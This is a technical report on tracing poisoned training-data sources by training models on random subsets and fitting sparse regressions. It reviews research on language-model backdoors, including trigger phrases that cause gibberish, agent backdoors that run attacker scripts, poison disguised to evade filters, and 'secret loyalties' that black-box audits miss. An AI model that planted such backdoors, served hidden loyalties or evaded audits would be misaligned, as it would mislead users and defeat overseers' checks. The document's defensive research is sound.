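# Identifying Poisoned Training Data Sources by Training on Random Subsets and Sparse Regression

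## Data sources, poisoning and the idea of removing sources at random

Training on random subsets, followed by sparse regression, is a method for finding which parts of a machine-learning model's training data cause a particular behaviour. A developer trains many versions of the model, each on a random selection of the data, measures the behaviour in every version, and identifies which pieces of data are statistically associated with it. This report considers how a developer can use the method to trace the source of misbehaviour that someone seems to have planted through the training data.

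A *data source* is a group of training examples that share an origin, such as a website, vendor, contributor or time window, and that the developer keeps or removes as a unit. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2022), which develops the method most fully, notes that many datasets already fall into such groups. Grouping by source helps in finding poisoned data because an attacker usually gets in through a particular channel, such as a vendor's account or a site with open comments. It also leaves far fewer candidates to examine, since a large model may learn from billions of documents but only hundreds or thousands of sources.

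*Poisoning* means planting examples in the training data to change how the trained model behaves, and a poisoned source is one that contains such examples. Some poisoning only makes a model worse, but the kind that matters more here plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. The trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

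Suppose a company trains a language model on 400 sources, such as crawled websites, licensed archives and question-and-answer sets from vendors. After release, a user notices that the model writes gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted this sort of backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They found that 250 such documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not.

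For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. If the 260 billion tokens were spread evenly over the company's 400 sources, each source would hold 650 million, so a single source containing all of the poison would still be more than 99.9% clean text.

### Why reading the data may not settle the matter

Before training anything, a developer should search the data for the phrase that the user reported. This would probably work in the gibberish case, since every poisoned document contains the exact trigger. Searching becomes unreliable when the reported phrase does not occur in the poisoned documents, or also occurs in many innocent ones.

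Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an example of both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and planted a backdoor that made the agents download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Much of the poison read like routine technical prose; one document was a programmer's note about an infrastructure fix. The backdoor also fired on paths that never occurred in the poison: on 92.7% of such test prompts, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Searching the training data for the exact path in a user's complaint would then find nothing, and searching for the company's name would return a large amount of ordinary text. Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either, because the poisoned models scored within a point of unpoisoned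 ones on standard benchmarks.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, went further and removed the visible content from the poison. They told a model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. They then discarded every answer in which a keyword list or a language-model judge could detect the target. The remaining answers were bland, such as temperature conversions, but models trained on them still picked up the affection. No filter they scored on this data caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The same types of filter caught every poisoned example in a conventional trigger-word attack, so the low detection rate was not simply due to bad filters. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would do better.

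Other attempts at screening have had mixed results. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned examples had an average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the benign ones, so a filter for odd-looking text would have kept them. An off-the-shelf quality classifier did rate every poisoned example in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but the attackers had not tried to disguise them. Inspection is still worth doing because it catches careless attackers.

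The amount of data to inspect is also large. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who post poison in public comment sections. They estimated that, after the usual filtering, such poison could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining datasets. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training corpus (0.067%).

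The developer wants to know which data made the model write gibberish. Even a perfect detector of strange documents would not establish this, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, outlier detectors take no account of the behaviour under investigation and so can pick out data that is odd but harmless. The developer can test for the cause directly by removing a source and retraining the model. A backdoor depends on its poison being in the training set, as Hu and colleagues' control models show: trained without poison, they never issued the malicious command on any prompt. Removing the source that contains the poison should therefore make the behaviour disappear, even if that source looks innocent.

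### Removing one source at a time

An *ablation* is an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. To ablate a data source, they train a new model without it, because the finished model has no separate part for that source that they could remove.

The simplest version is *leave-one-out*. The developer first chooses an outcome score, a number that says how strongly a model shows the suspect behaviour; in the running case it could be the share of prompts containing the phrase that the model answers with gibberish. Write *U*(*S*) for the score of a model trained on the full set of sources *S*. The leave-one-out effect of source *n* is then

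*U*(*S*) − *U*(*S* without *n*).

If the full model scores 0.90 and the model retrained without source 217 scores 0.02, the effect of source 217 is 0.88 and the search can stop. Testing all 400 sources this way takes 400 retrainings.

In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, applied this comparison to whole sources, whereas earlier work had tested data points one by one. They sorted the untrusted data into segments by provenance, the record of where each data point came from (such as the device, user account or firmware version). They assumed that an attacker who controls one sensor poisons only that sensor's data. For each segment, they trained one model with it and one without it, and compared their accuracy on trusted data. If the model without the segment did better, they flagged the segment and removed it permanently before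 testing the next. Grouping reduced the number of retrainings from one or more per data point to one per segment, and made the harm done by each attacker easier to see.

They also worked out what to do when no trusted data exists. The test data may then contain poison too, so a dishonest source's test points can make its own training data look useful. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test points now counted as errors. Removing the same source from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93%, which revealed that the source was poisoned.

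Their experiments were small and used simple classifiers and, in the main tests, about ten devices. With ten data points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 68% to 80%, compared with 87% for perfect detection. With seven tenths compromised, it did not improve accuracy. In one setting with fifty points per device, accuracy was slightly lower with filtering (83%) than with no defence (86%), which is consistent with their warning that wrongly discarding a large honest segment does real damage.

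Two features of this work limit its use against backdoors. First, Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, so the developer has to score the planted behaviour itself, which is easy once someone has noticed it. Second, and harder to fix, they treated sources as independent and left colluding sources to future work. Leave-one-out often shows no effect when other sources can sustain the behaviour by themselves.

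### Removing many sources at random

The random-subset method keeps the logic of ablation but removes many sources at once, in a different combination each time. It has five steps.

1. List the sources. The developer divides the training data into *N* sources and records which examples belong to which.
2. Draw subsets. For each planned training run, a random draw decides separately for every source whether it stays. The chance of staying is the inclusion probability, *p*. With 400 sources and *p* at one half, a subset holds about 200 of them.
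3. Train. Each subset yields one model, a *subset model*, from the same training recipe.
4. Measure. The developer computes the outcome score of every subset model, for instance by giving each one the same prompts with the suspicious phrase in them.
5. Regress. A linear regression predicts the score from the list of sources that were present and gives each source a coefficient, its estimated effect. The usual choice is LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero.

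An invented example shows why this can work with fewer models than sources. Suppose the company trains 100 subset models at *p* = ½, and source 217 alone carries the poison. About 50 of the models include source 217 and have an average score of 0.85, while the other 50 average 0.05. For a clean source, such as source 12, the two averages might be 0.47 and 0.43, because about half the models in each group include source 217. The same 100 models can be used to test all 400 sources, whereas each retraining in leave-one-out gives information about only one.

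Simple averages are not quite enough. With 399 clean sources and only 100 models, a few clean sources will show gaps of 0.2 or more because they happened to be in many of the same subsets as source 217. The last step therefore fits all the sources together. Once the regression attributes the gibberish to source 217, there is little left for these clean sources to explain. Because 100 measurements cannot determine 400 unknown effects in general, the regression also assumes *sparsity*: only *k* of the *N* sources affect the score, with *k* much smaller than *N*.

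### Where the method came from

The ideas behind this method predate concern about poisoned language models. One is data valuation, which estimates how much each piece of training data is worth. Researchers in this field borrowed the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory that credits each player with what they add, on average, to groups of the other players. Computing it exactly for training data would mean training a model on every possible subset of the sources, which is infeasible with more than a few dozen.

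The randomization comes from causal inference. If a coin toss decides whether a source goes into the training set, its presence is unrelated to that of any other source, so a consistent difference in the score is an effect of the source itself. Medical trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo for the same reason, though here each training run is like a patient who receives about 200 drugs at once. The third ingredient is sparse recovery, a branch of statistics and signal processing that shows how to find a few non-zero quantities among many using fewer measurements than unknowns. Lin and colleagues also name a direct forerunner, the 2015 system Sunlight, which used a similar method to detect targeting but with a single inclusion probability.

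Two papers brought these strands together for training data in 2022. In February, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked whether one could predict a model's output on a given input purely from the list of training examples it had seen. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, and fitted a sparse linear function for each input. The predictions correlated with the real outputs at above 0.99. More usefully for an investigator, the functions could estimate the effect of removing particular training images. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made the classifier get the answer wrong. This was strong evidence that even a crude weighted list of which examples were present can capture cause and effect in the training of a neural network. However,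 the study concerned single examples, and 300,000 training runs are feasible only for very small models.

Lin and colleagues' paper followed in June. They defined the *average marginal effect* (AME) of a data point or source as the mean change in the outcome score when it is added to a random subset of the others, and proved that under sparsity the number of subset models needed grows only with *k* times the logarithm of *N*. They made data poisoning a main test case, and in several experiments they grouped the data into sources, such as reviews by user and photographs by web address.

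The developer ends up with a list of the sources that contribute causally to one measured behaviour, and an estimate of how much each contributes. The list covers only that behaviour. If another vendor had planted a second backdoor with a different trigger, the developer would have no reason to accuse that vendor based on the gibberish score, and would have to measure the second behaviour separately. Lin and colleagues tested this with three different backdoors in the same image set. For each misclassified picture, nearly all the training images that their method identified carried the matching trigger, whereas a detector based on outliers grouped all three attacks together with many clean images.

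## What must be recorded and measured

The method needs a complete record of which source each training example came from and the ability to train the model again, both of which must exist before anyone suspects an attack. During the investigation, the developer must also produce a table of which sources went into each subset model and an outcome score for each of those models.

Developers must label each document with its source when the data arrives and keep the label attached through every later step. They usually clean the documents, delete duplicates and shuffle the rest into one long stream, and after that nobody can tell from a paragraph which vendor supplied it. Gaps or errors in the labels carry over into the result. Retraining requires the labelled data and the original training code and settings.

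A defender who has the model but not its training data cannot use this method, because they have nothing to draw subsets from. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences, assumes this kind of defender. It notes that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that an outside auditor of a downloadable model never had the training data.

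In the running example of 400 sources and 100 subset models, the developer's table would look like this. The scores are invented, and a 1 means that the subset contained the source.

| Subset model | Source 1 | Source 12 | … | Source 217 | … | Source 400 | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 1 | … | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 | … | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | … | 1 | 0.81 |
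| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | … | 1 | 0.07 |

The full table has 40,000 membership entries and 100 scores. The regression uses nothing else.

### Choosing the outcome score

The outcome score is a function of a trained model. Lin and colleagues write it as *Q*, which returns a number between 0 and 1, so *U*(*S*) is *Q* applied to the model trained on *S*. For an image classifier, *Q* could be the model's confidence in one label for one picture, or its accuracy on a test set. The developer must apply the same *Q* to every subset model, with the same prompts and sampling settings, or the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the data.

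The crudest measure of a backdoor is a yes/no result, such as whether more than half the answers are gibberish. Models that write gibberish 2%, 30% and 45% of the time then all score 0, although the differences between them could help to locate the poison. Little information is lost if the backdoor is nearly always either fully present or absent. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, saw a backdoor appear abruptly when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a fixed trigger sentence with a fixed reply. Most of the change happened between 640 and 832 training examples, and by 896 the model gave the planted reply every time.

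A success rate over many prompts keeps the intermediate values, but it still fails when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a weak backdoor raises the chance of the attacker's output from 0.0001 to 0.002 per answer. If the developer collects 100 answers from each model, about 82% of the backdoored models won't produce that output in any of them, and will look the same as the clean models.

A continuous score avoids this problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can compute the probability of the attacker's target text without waiting for the model to write it. The twentyfold difference between 0.0001 and 0.002 then shows up in every model. Of the three, a continuous score therefore gives the most information per trained model, and its advantage is largest for weak backdoors.

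Measuring the probability of a target text requires knowing that text, as with a planted shell command. For random gibberish, which has no known target, the developer could instead measure the perplexity of each answer under another language model. Using log probabilities also requires some care, because a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million counts as much as a rise from 1% to certainty, and only the latter matters to users.

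The score should also separate the backdoor from general bad behaviour. In one set of Hughes and colleagues' models, the trigger was meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests. The 12-billion-parameter model with the strongest such backdoor complied with 79% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present, but also with 45% when it was absent. If a developer scored only the triggered prompts, a clean source that makes the model more compliant in general would get a positive coefficient. Running each prompt with and without the trigger and taking the difference removes most of this effect. However, a poisoned source can also make the backdoor fire without the trigger, so it is safer to store both rates and look at each. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor gave its planted reply on 21% of untriggered inputs at one stage of training, before this fell to 1%.

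Another model often has to judge the answers. When Lamerton and Roger checked their judge by hand on 50 conversations, it agreed with them on 45, and all five errors were false alarms. Such errors do little harm if they are equally common for every subset model. If a judge flags 10% of the answers that lack the planted behaviour and all of the answers that show it, a true gap of 0.80 between models with and without a source shrinks to 0.72, and the ranking of the sources stays the same. A judge that mistakes some style of writing for the planted behaviour is more dangerous, because the regression will then attribute the behaviour to whichever source teaches that style.

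### Seed noise

Two models trained on exactly the same sources will still score differently, because training starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the *seed* determines both, and the resulting variation in the outcome score is called *seed noise*. Because of this noise, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) repeats the same backdoor design at several seeds to guard against a chance result from one model.

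Seed noise sets a limit on how much more testing can achieve. Let *q* be the average rate of gibberish for a group of models, *s* the standard deviation of the rate between seeds, and *J* the number of prompts. If each prompt gets one independent answer, the variance of a measured rate is

*s*² + (*q*(1 − *q*) − *s*²) / *J*.

In the running example, *q* is 0.85 for models with source 217 and 0.05 for the others. If *s* is 0.10, the variance averaged over the two groups is 0.0875 with one prompt per model, 0.0108 with 100 prompts and 0.0101 with 1,000. Going from one prompt to 100 therefore helps as much as training eight times as many models, and takes far less compute. Going from 100 to 1,000 is hardly worth doing, since almost all the remaining variation comes from the seeds.

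For estimating the effects of sources, training on a new subset is usually better than training on the same subset twice and averaging the scores. A repeat averages out only the seed noise, whereas a new subset also averages out the influence of the other sources that happened to be present. Suppose seed noise and the other sources each contribute a variance of 0.01 to a model's score. With 100 different subsets, the difference in average score between models with and without a given source has a standard error of 0.028. With 50 subsets trained on twice each, the standard error is 0.035. If the developer trained on every subset twice, matching the precision of 100 different subsets would take 150 training runs.

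Repeated runs on one subset with different seeds measure the noise in the score. Before training 100 models, a developer can train a handful this way to see whether the score is stable enough to use. The variance of these runs also helps later if the regression fits badly. If it is 0.01 and the variance of the regression's errors is 0.03, seeds cannot explain the difference, which suggests that the sources do not act independently. Repeats also make sense at the end, when a single comparison of the model with and without the main suspected source may decide whether a company drops a vendor.

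### One set of models, many questions

The random subsets do not depend on the behaviour under investigation, so Lin and colleagues split the work into two phases. In the offline phase, they draw the subsets and train the models. In the online phase, they choose a score, compute it for each stored model and fit the regression. Investigating a new behaviour requires only the online phase. They ran 40 queries on 739 stored image classifiers in about 22 minutes on a single graphics card. They relied on this reuse to separate three backdoors in one image set.

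A developer could therefore train the subset models before anything goes wrong and keep them. If a yes/no score turns out to be uninformative, the developer can compute probabilities from the same models instead. But someone who tries twenty scores will probably find one that makes a clean source look poisoned, so the developer should choose the main score before seeing any coefficients.

### The behaviour must already be known

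Every score so far depends on someone having seen the behaviour or knowing an input that produces it. If the company tested its 100 subset models on ordinary prompts, nearly all would score close to zero, even though about half were trained on source 217, so the regression would have no differences in score to explain.

One failing prompt from one user is enough, because the developer can give the whole prompt to every subset model without knowing which words in it form the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that Lin and colleagues' defence depends on attack details that the defender typically does not know. The objection is fair for a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used, since no user will have reported a failing prompt.

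Khaddaj and colleagues tried to detect backdoors without relying on a symptom. They first argue that a backdoor can't be defined from the data alone. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing any labels. The trained classifier then tended to label pictures containing hats as cats. Untouched datasets contain similar shortcuts. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change an ImageNet classifier's answer to "tennis ball". The training algorithm doesn't distinguish between a planted hat and a natural tennis ball, so any detection method must rely on an assumption about how the planted one differs.

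They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, where a feature is any property that an image either has or lacks. To measure a feature's strength, they consider models trained with exactly *k* examples that have the feature, and average the models' output on other examples that have it. This average is *g*(*k*). The feature's strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the gain from training on one more such example. More precisely, they assume that when a certain fraction of the poison is present, the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the same number of images.

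Part of the justification is that a working backdoor has a low *g* with no poison and a high *g* with all of it, so the curve must rise steeply somewhere. But the steep rise may not occur at the fraction the researchers measure, and an innocent feature's curve may rise faster. The researchers answer the second objection by arguing that a stronger innocent feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable if the goal is a robust classifier, but it does not help identify which vendor poisoned the data.

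The researchers used datamodels, the linear functions from Ilyas and colleagues' study, to find the feature. For each attack, they trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a datamodel for every training image. The outcome was the classification margin, a continuous measure of how decisively a model favours the correct label. Scoring the models on the training images replaces the missing symptom, because the poisoned images already contain the trigger. Each poisoned image raises the margin on the others, so they form a group whose members have unusually large effects on one another. A search algorithm looked for such groups, and the researchers removed the images it selected most often.

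Across eight attacks, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by two or three points. An older defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight attacks and worse in the other two, so the gain over existing methods was modest. In one attack, the assumption failed at first because there was so much poison that a random half of the images always contained enough for the full effect, and one more poisoned image made no difference. Using random subsets of 30% instead fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at which images were poisoned, which a real defender could not do.

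Extending the idea to sources would require scoring every subset model on text from each of the 400 sources. Khaddaj and colleagues did not try this, and it would probably be harder. Source 217 is almost all clean text, so its score would mostly reflect ordinary writing. Training on one medical website would also help the model predict text from another, so what the two have in common could easily look like the strongest shared feature.

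### Recovering the symptom from the model

A developer might instead look for the trigger in the finished model and then use it in the outcome score. Hughes and colleagues tested this for a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Their models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours included no longer refusing requests, labelling harmful requests as safe and becoming negative about a topic or person.

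Their simplest method worked best. They inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This overstates what a real defender could achieve, because the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate pool and tested each candidate in the position used in training. Longer triggers are much harder to guess. One trigger in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has more than 10¹⁸ four-token combinations.

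Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They converged on generic jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Generic jailbreaks also interfered with the token search. In one model, half of the random tokens produced harmful compliance at least 53% of the time, and in another, the true trigger ranked 345th. If the developer builds the outcome score around a jailbreak, the regression may correctly identify the sources that weaken safety training but miss the poisoned one.

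Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones by also measuring how each candidate interacts with the model's parameters. The defender may not need the exact trigger, since a backdoor planted with phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* returned "ledger" as its top candidate for the phrase above without any hint that the model had a backdoor. A developer could search the training data for that word.

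A Microsoft scanner also works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training data it has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Hughes and colleagues caution that it assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

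Fixed phrases are the easier case. Lamerton and Roger studied a *secret loyalty*, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or organisation. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when the user held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models encouraged it in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, and almost never when the user was moderate or the politician was someone else.

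They then audited the models through conversation alone, giving the auditor increasing amounts of information and using five techniques, such as direct questioning and writing the start of the model's answer for it. Until the auditor knew the politician's name, none of 1,800 answers from the trained models revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. With the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. An automated auditing agent did little better. Even when the agent knew everything, the smallest *untrained* model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so a developer who relied on such audits could look for the source of a backdoor that does not exist.

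Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned; at about 3%, one of three was. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger expect such a monitor to miss disguised poison like that in Draganov and colleagues' work. Still, a single suspicious conversation can show the developer what behaviour to test for. The developer can then write test prompts based on it and run them on the subset models to find out whether its source, or another, causes the behaviour.

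### The case for tamper-proof records

All of this depends on the training data still being available to read and retrain on. Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026), which he presents as a rough research note, argues for keeping it. He is concerned about attackers who plant secret loyalties in AI systems that can do AI research, since those systems could pass the loyalties on to their successors. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee or a misaligned AI system.

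Davidson compares three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its models, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B leaves out the record. Plan C has only the audits, and he suspects leading AI companies are at this level now. He expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run, because without the record an attacker can add data that the company never knows about. With a complete record, the company can filter the data before training and use it to guide audits afterwards.

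Random-subset experiments need the record for much the same reason, although he does not propose it as a basis for them. If an employee adds files to a training run without logging them, the files will also be missing from the membership table, and the regression cannot assign them a coefficient. An ordinary log offers little protection if the same employee can edit it.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have such tracking by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI will have made the engineering easier. He would still put slightly more new research effort into Plan B (about 55%, versus 40% for Plan A), in case very capable systems arrive within a few years and the tracking isn't ready.

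## How the random subsets are drawn

The developer must next decide how much of the data each subset model should see. The running example used half of the sources, which can be a poor choice, as a poisoning experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. They poisoned 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, using a small red square as the trigger. They then trained classifiers on random subsets containing from about 1% to 99% of the images, and measured how confidently each one gave the attacker's label to a test picture with the square. This score was near zero for the smallest subsets, rose somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data, and stayed near one above that, so removing up to half of the images at random made no difference.

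A random half of the data still contains about 25 of the 50 poisoned images, which was evidently enough for the poisoning to work. Leave-one-out removes a single image from the full dataset and leaves at least 49 poisoned ones. The score barely changes with that many present, so leave-one-out gives every image an effect near zero, whether poisoned or clean. Yet the poisoned images together cause the whole rise in the score. A tenth of the data contains about five of them, so the 20 or so extra ones in a random half must each add around 0.05 to the score on average.

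Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem by retraining, in a version of the attack with 20 poisoned images. They trained 39 models, leaving a different image out each time. Of these images, 20 were poisoned and 19 were clean ones that an approximate method had rated as unusually high or low in influence. Many of the poisoned images had effects almost as low as those of the clean ones, so more accurate estimates of leave-one-out effects would not have helped.

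Leave-one-out found source 217 in the running example only because no other source contained the poison. It would probably have found nothing if the gibberish had been planted through 50 of the 400 sources.

### The average marginal effect

The remedy is to measure what a source adds to smaller training sets, where its presence can still make a difference. Since nobody knows in advance which sizes those are, Lin and colleagues average over several. In symbols, the average marginal effect of source *n* is

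AME(*n*) = E[*U*(*S*′ with *n* added) − *U*(*S*′)],

where E stands for the average over random draws and *S*′ is a random subset of the sources other than *n*. To draw *S*′, they first pick an inclusion probability *p* from some chosen distribution, and then keep each of the other sources with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The answer depends on that distribution. If a source matters only in small training sets, its AME will be large when most draws of *p* are low and close to zero when most are high.

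Taken literally, the formula calls for pairs of models that differ in one source, and a separate set of pairs for each of the 400 sources. Independent inclusion makes this unnecessary. At a fixed *p*, the other 399 sources have the same distribution in the subsets that contain source *n* as in those that do not. The AME is then simply the difference between two averages:

AME(*n*) = E[*U* | *n* present] − E[*U* | *n* absent].

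If the sources were not drawn independently, the two averages could differ for other reasons. For example, if the developer always kept or dropped all the web forums together, every forum would get the same score difference as the poisoned one, and more training runs would not distinguish them.

Varying *p* from subset to subset causes a milder problem of the same kind. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A subset that contains source 12 probably had a high *p*, so it has a 60% chance of also containing source 217, against 40% for subsets without source 12. If models with source 217 score 0.85 and the others 0.05, the average score is 0.53 with source 12 and 0.37 without it, a gap of 0.16 even though source 12 is clean. The comparison is a proper randomized experiment only among subsets with the same *p*, and Lin and colleagues adjust for this when they code presence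 and absence for the regression.

### Choosing the inclusion probability

If a source has the same effect regardless of which other sources are included, as source 217 does in the running example, *p* = ½ is the most efficient choice because it makes the groups of models trained with and without the source equal in size. At *p* = 0.1, only about 10 of 100 models would be trained on the source. If scores vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 times as large as at *p* = ½, and the developer would need 2.8 times as many models to get the same precision.

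But precision doesn't help where the response curve is flat. Lin and colleagues tested a fixed *p* of ½ on handwritten digits from 3,578 writers, 10 of whom were poisoned sources, and found 7.8% of the poisoned writers on average. Drawing *p* from the four values above raised this to 78.9% with the same number of models, about 1,900. Neither version flagged any clean writers. Khaddaj and colleagues hit the same flat region with random halves and had to use random 30% subsets instead.

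No other single value of *p* worked everywhere either. At *p* = 0.2, the method did well on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images but not with 20. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the number of poisoned images, since a subset at *p* = 0.2 contains about ten of them in the first case and four in the second. The best value also varied between test pictures in the same poisoned dataset. For one picture, the method found half of the poisoned images at *p* = 0.4 and none at *p* = 0.6. For another, it found only 15% at *p* = 0.4 and a quarter at *p* = 0.6. The best value may depend partly on whether the poisoned sources can substitute for one another or only work together.

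Using a grid of values wastes some of the training. With 100 models and four values, only about 25 models are trained at each value, and the score may depend on the poison at just one or two of those values. In Lin and colleagues' tests, however, including uninformative values rarely hurt, and the full grid often did better than the best single value. They used a lower grid, from 0.01 to 0.5, when they made each subset model by briefly retraining the finished model instead of starting from scratch. The finished model already has the backdoor, and even a few remaining poisoned examples can preserve it.

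A developer can also estimate the curve of average score against *p* before training the full set of models. Three models at each of five values of *p* would take 15 training runs, all of which could be reused in the regression. If the average score is the same at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the remaining runs should use lower values. If only one source is poisoned, the average rises linearly with *p*, and individual models score either high or low, with little in between. Fifteen runs would give only a rough estimate of the curve, but a flat stretch as wide as the one in CIFAR-10 should be visible.

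### Fixed sizes and balanced designs

When each source is included independently, subset sizes vary by chance. At *p* = ½, a subset of the 400 sources has 200 on average, but about one in twenty will have fewer than 180 or more than 220. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this in their datamodels by fixing the subset size. They trained a separate pool of models for each of four sizes, using random subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the training images. The largest pool for CIFAR-10, at 10%, had 1.5 million models.

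The number of images is the same for every subset in a pool, so it cannot influence a comparison within that pool. However, whether one source is included now depends slightly on which others are. If exactly 200 of 400 sources stay, a subset that contains source 217 has room for 199 others, and a subset without it has room for 200. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing a random other source with source 217. With hundreds of sources, most of them harmless, this is almost the same as the effect of adding it. A larger drawback is that each pool covers only one point on the response curve. Ilyas and colleagues found that the most useful fraction varied by setting, so they trained several pools.

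A third design fixes the number of subsets that each item appears in. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) assigned every training example to exactly *d* randomly chosen subsets. Under independent inclusion, some sources appear in more subsets than others by chance. This matters little at *p* = ½. With 100 subsets, the least-used of 400 sources might appear in only 35, but this raises the standard error of its estimated effect by just 5%. With the same number of subsets at *p* = 0.05, two or three of the 400 sources would probably appear in none, and the developer could learn nothing about them. Putting every source in exactly five subsets would prevent that.

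Dagli and colleagues compared their design, which fixes the number of subsets each example appears in, with independent inclusion at *p* = ½. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets. Across four language models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.16 to 0.18 with their design and 0.13 to 0.15 with independent inclusion. The gap was consistent, but it's hard to attribute to balance because the two designs also differed in density. Independent inclusion at ½ puts each example in about half of the subsets, whereas their theory requires a number that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Balance matters little at *p* = ½, so density probably explains more of the difference.

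The theoretical argument against the dense design is also limited, because it shows only that the proof does not cover such designs. The proof requires any two examples to share less than a third of their subsets, and at *p* = ½ they share about half. Dagli and colleagues themselves note that classical results in sparse recovery rely on dense random designs and need about as few measurements.

It is also unclear whether the result would hold for real retraining. To make their attributions, Dagli and colleagues kept one finished model and learned small adjustments to its internal activations that imitate the effect of each subset, rather than training a model on each one. A sparse design has no drawback there, but in real training it produces very small training sets. If each of 400 sources appears in five of 100 subsets, the average subset has only 20 sources. A balanced design also requires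 the developer to fix the number of subsets beforehand, whereas with independent inclusion they can train 50 models, look at the results and add more.

For a developer who plans to retrain, the safest default seems to be including each source independently, using a grid of inclusion probabilities. This covers several parts of the response curve, and it can be nested when sources contain smaller units, such as the users of a website.

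### The connection to the Shapley value

If *p* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value, which here is the average amount a source adds to the score when the sources join the training set one at a time in random order.

To see why the two agree, start with a fixed *p*. The number of other sources in *S*′ then follows a binomial distribution with *N* − 1 trials. Averaging over all values of *p* gives the chance that *S*′ has exactly *j* sources:

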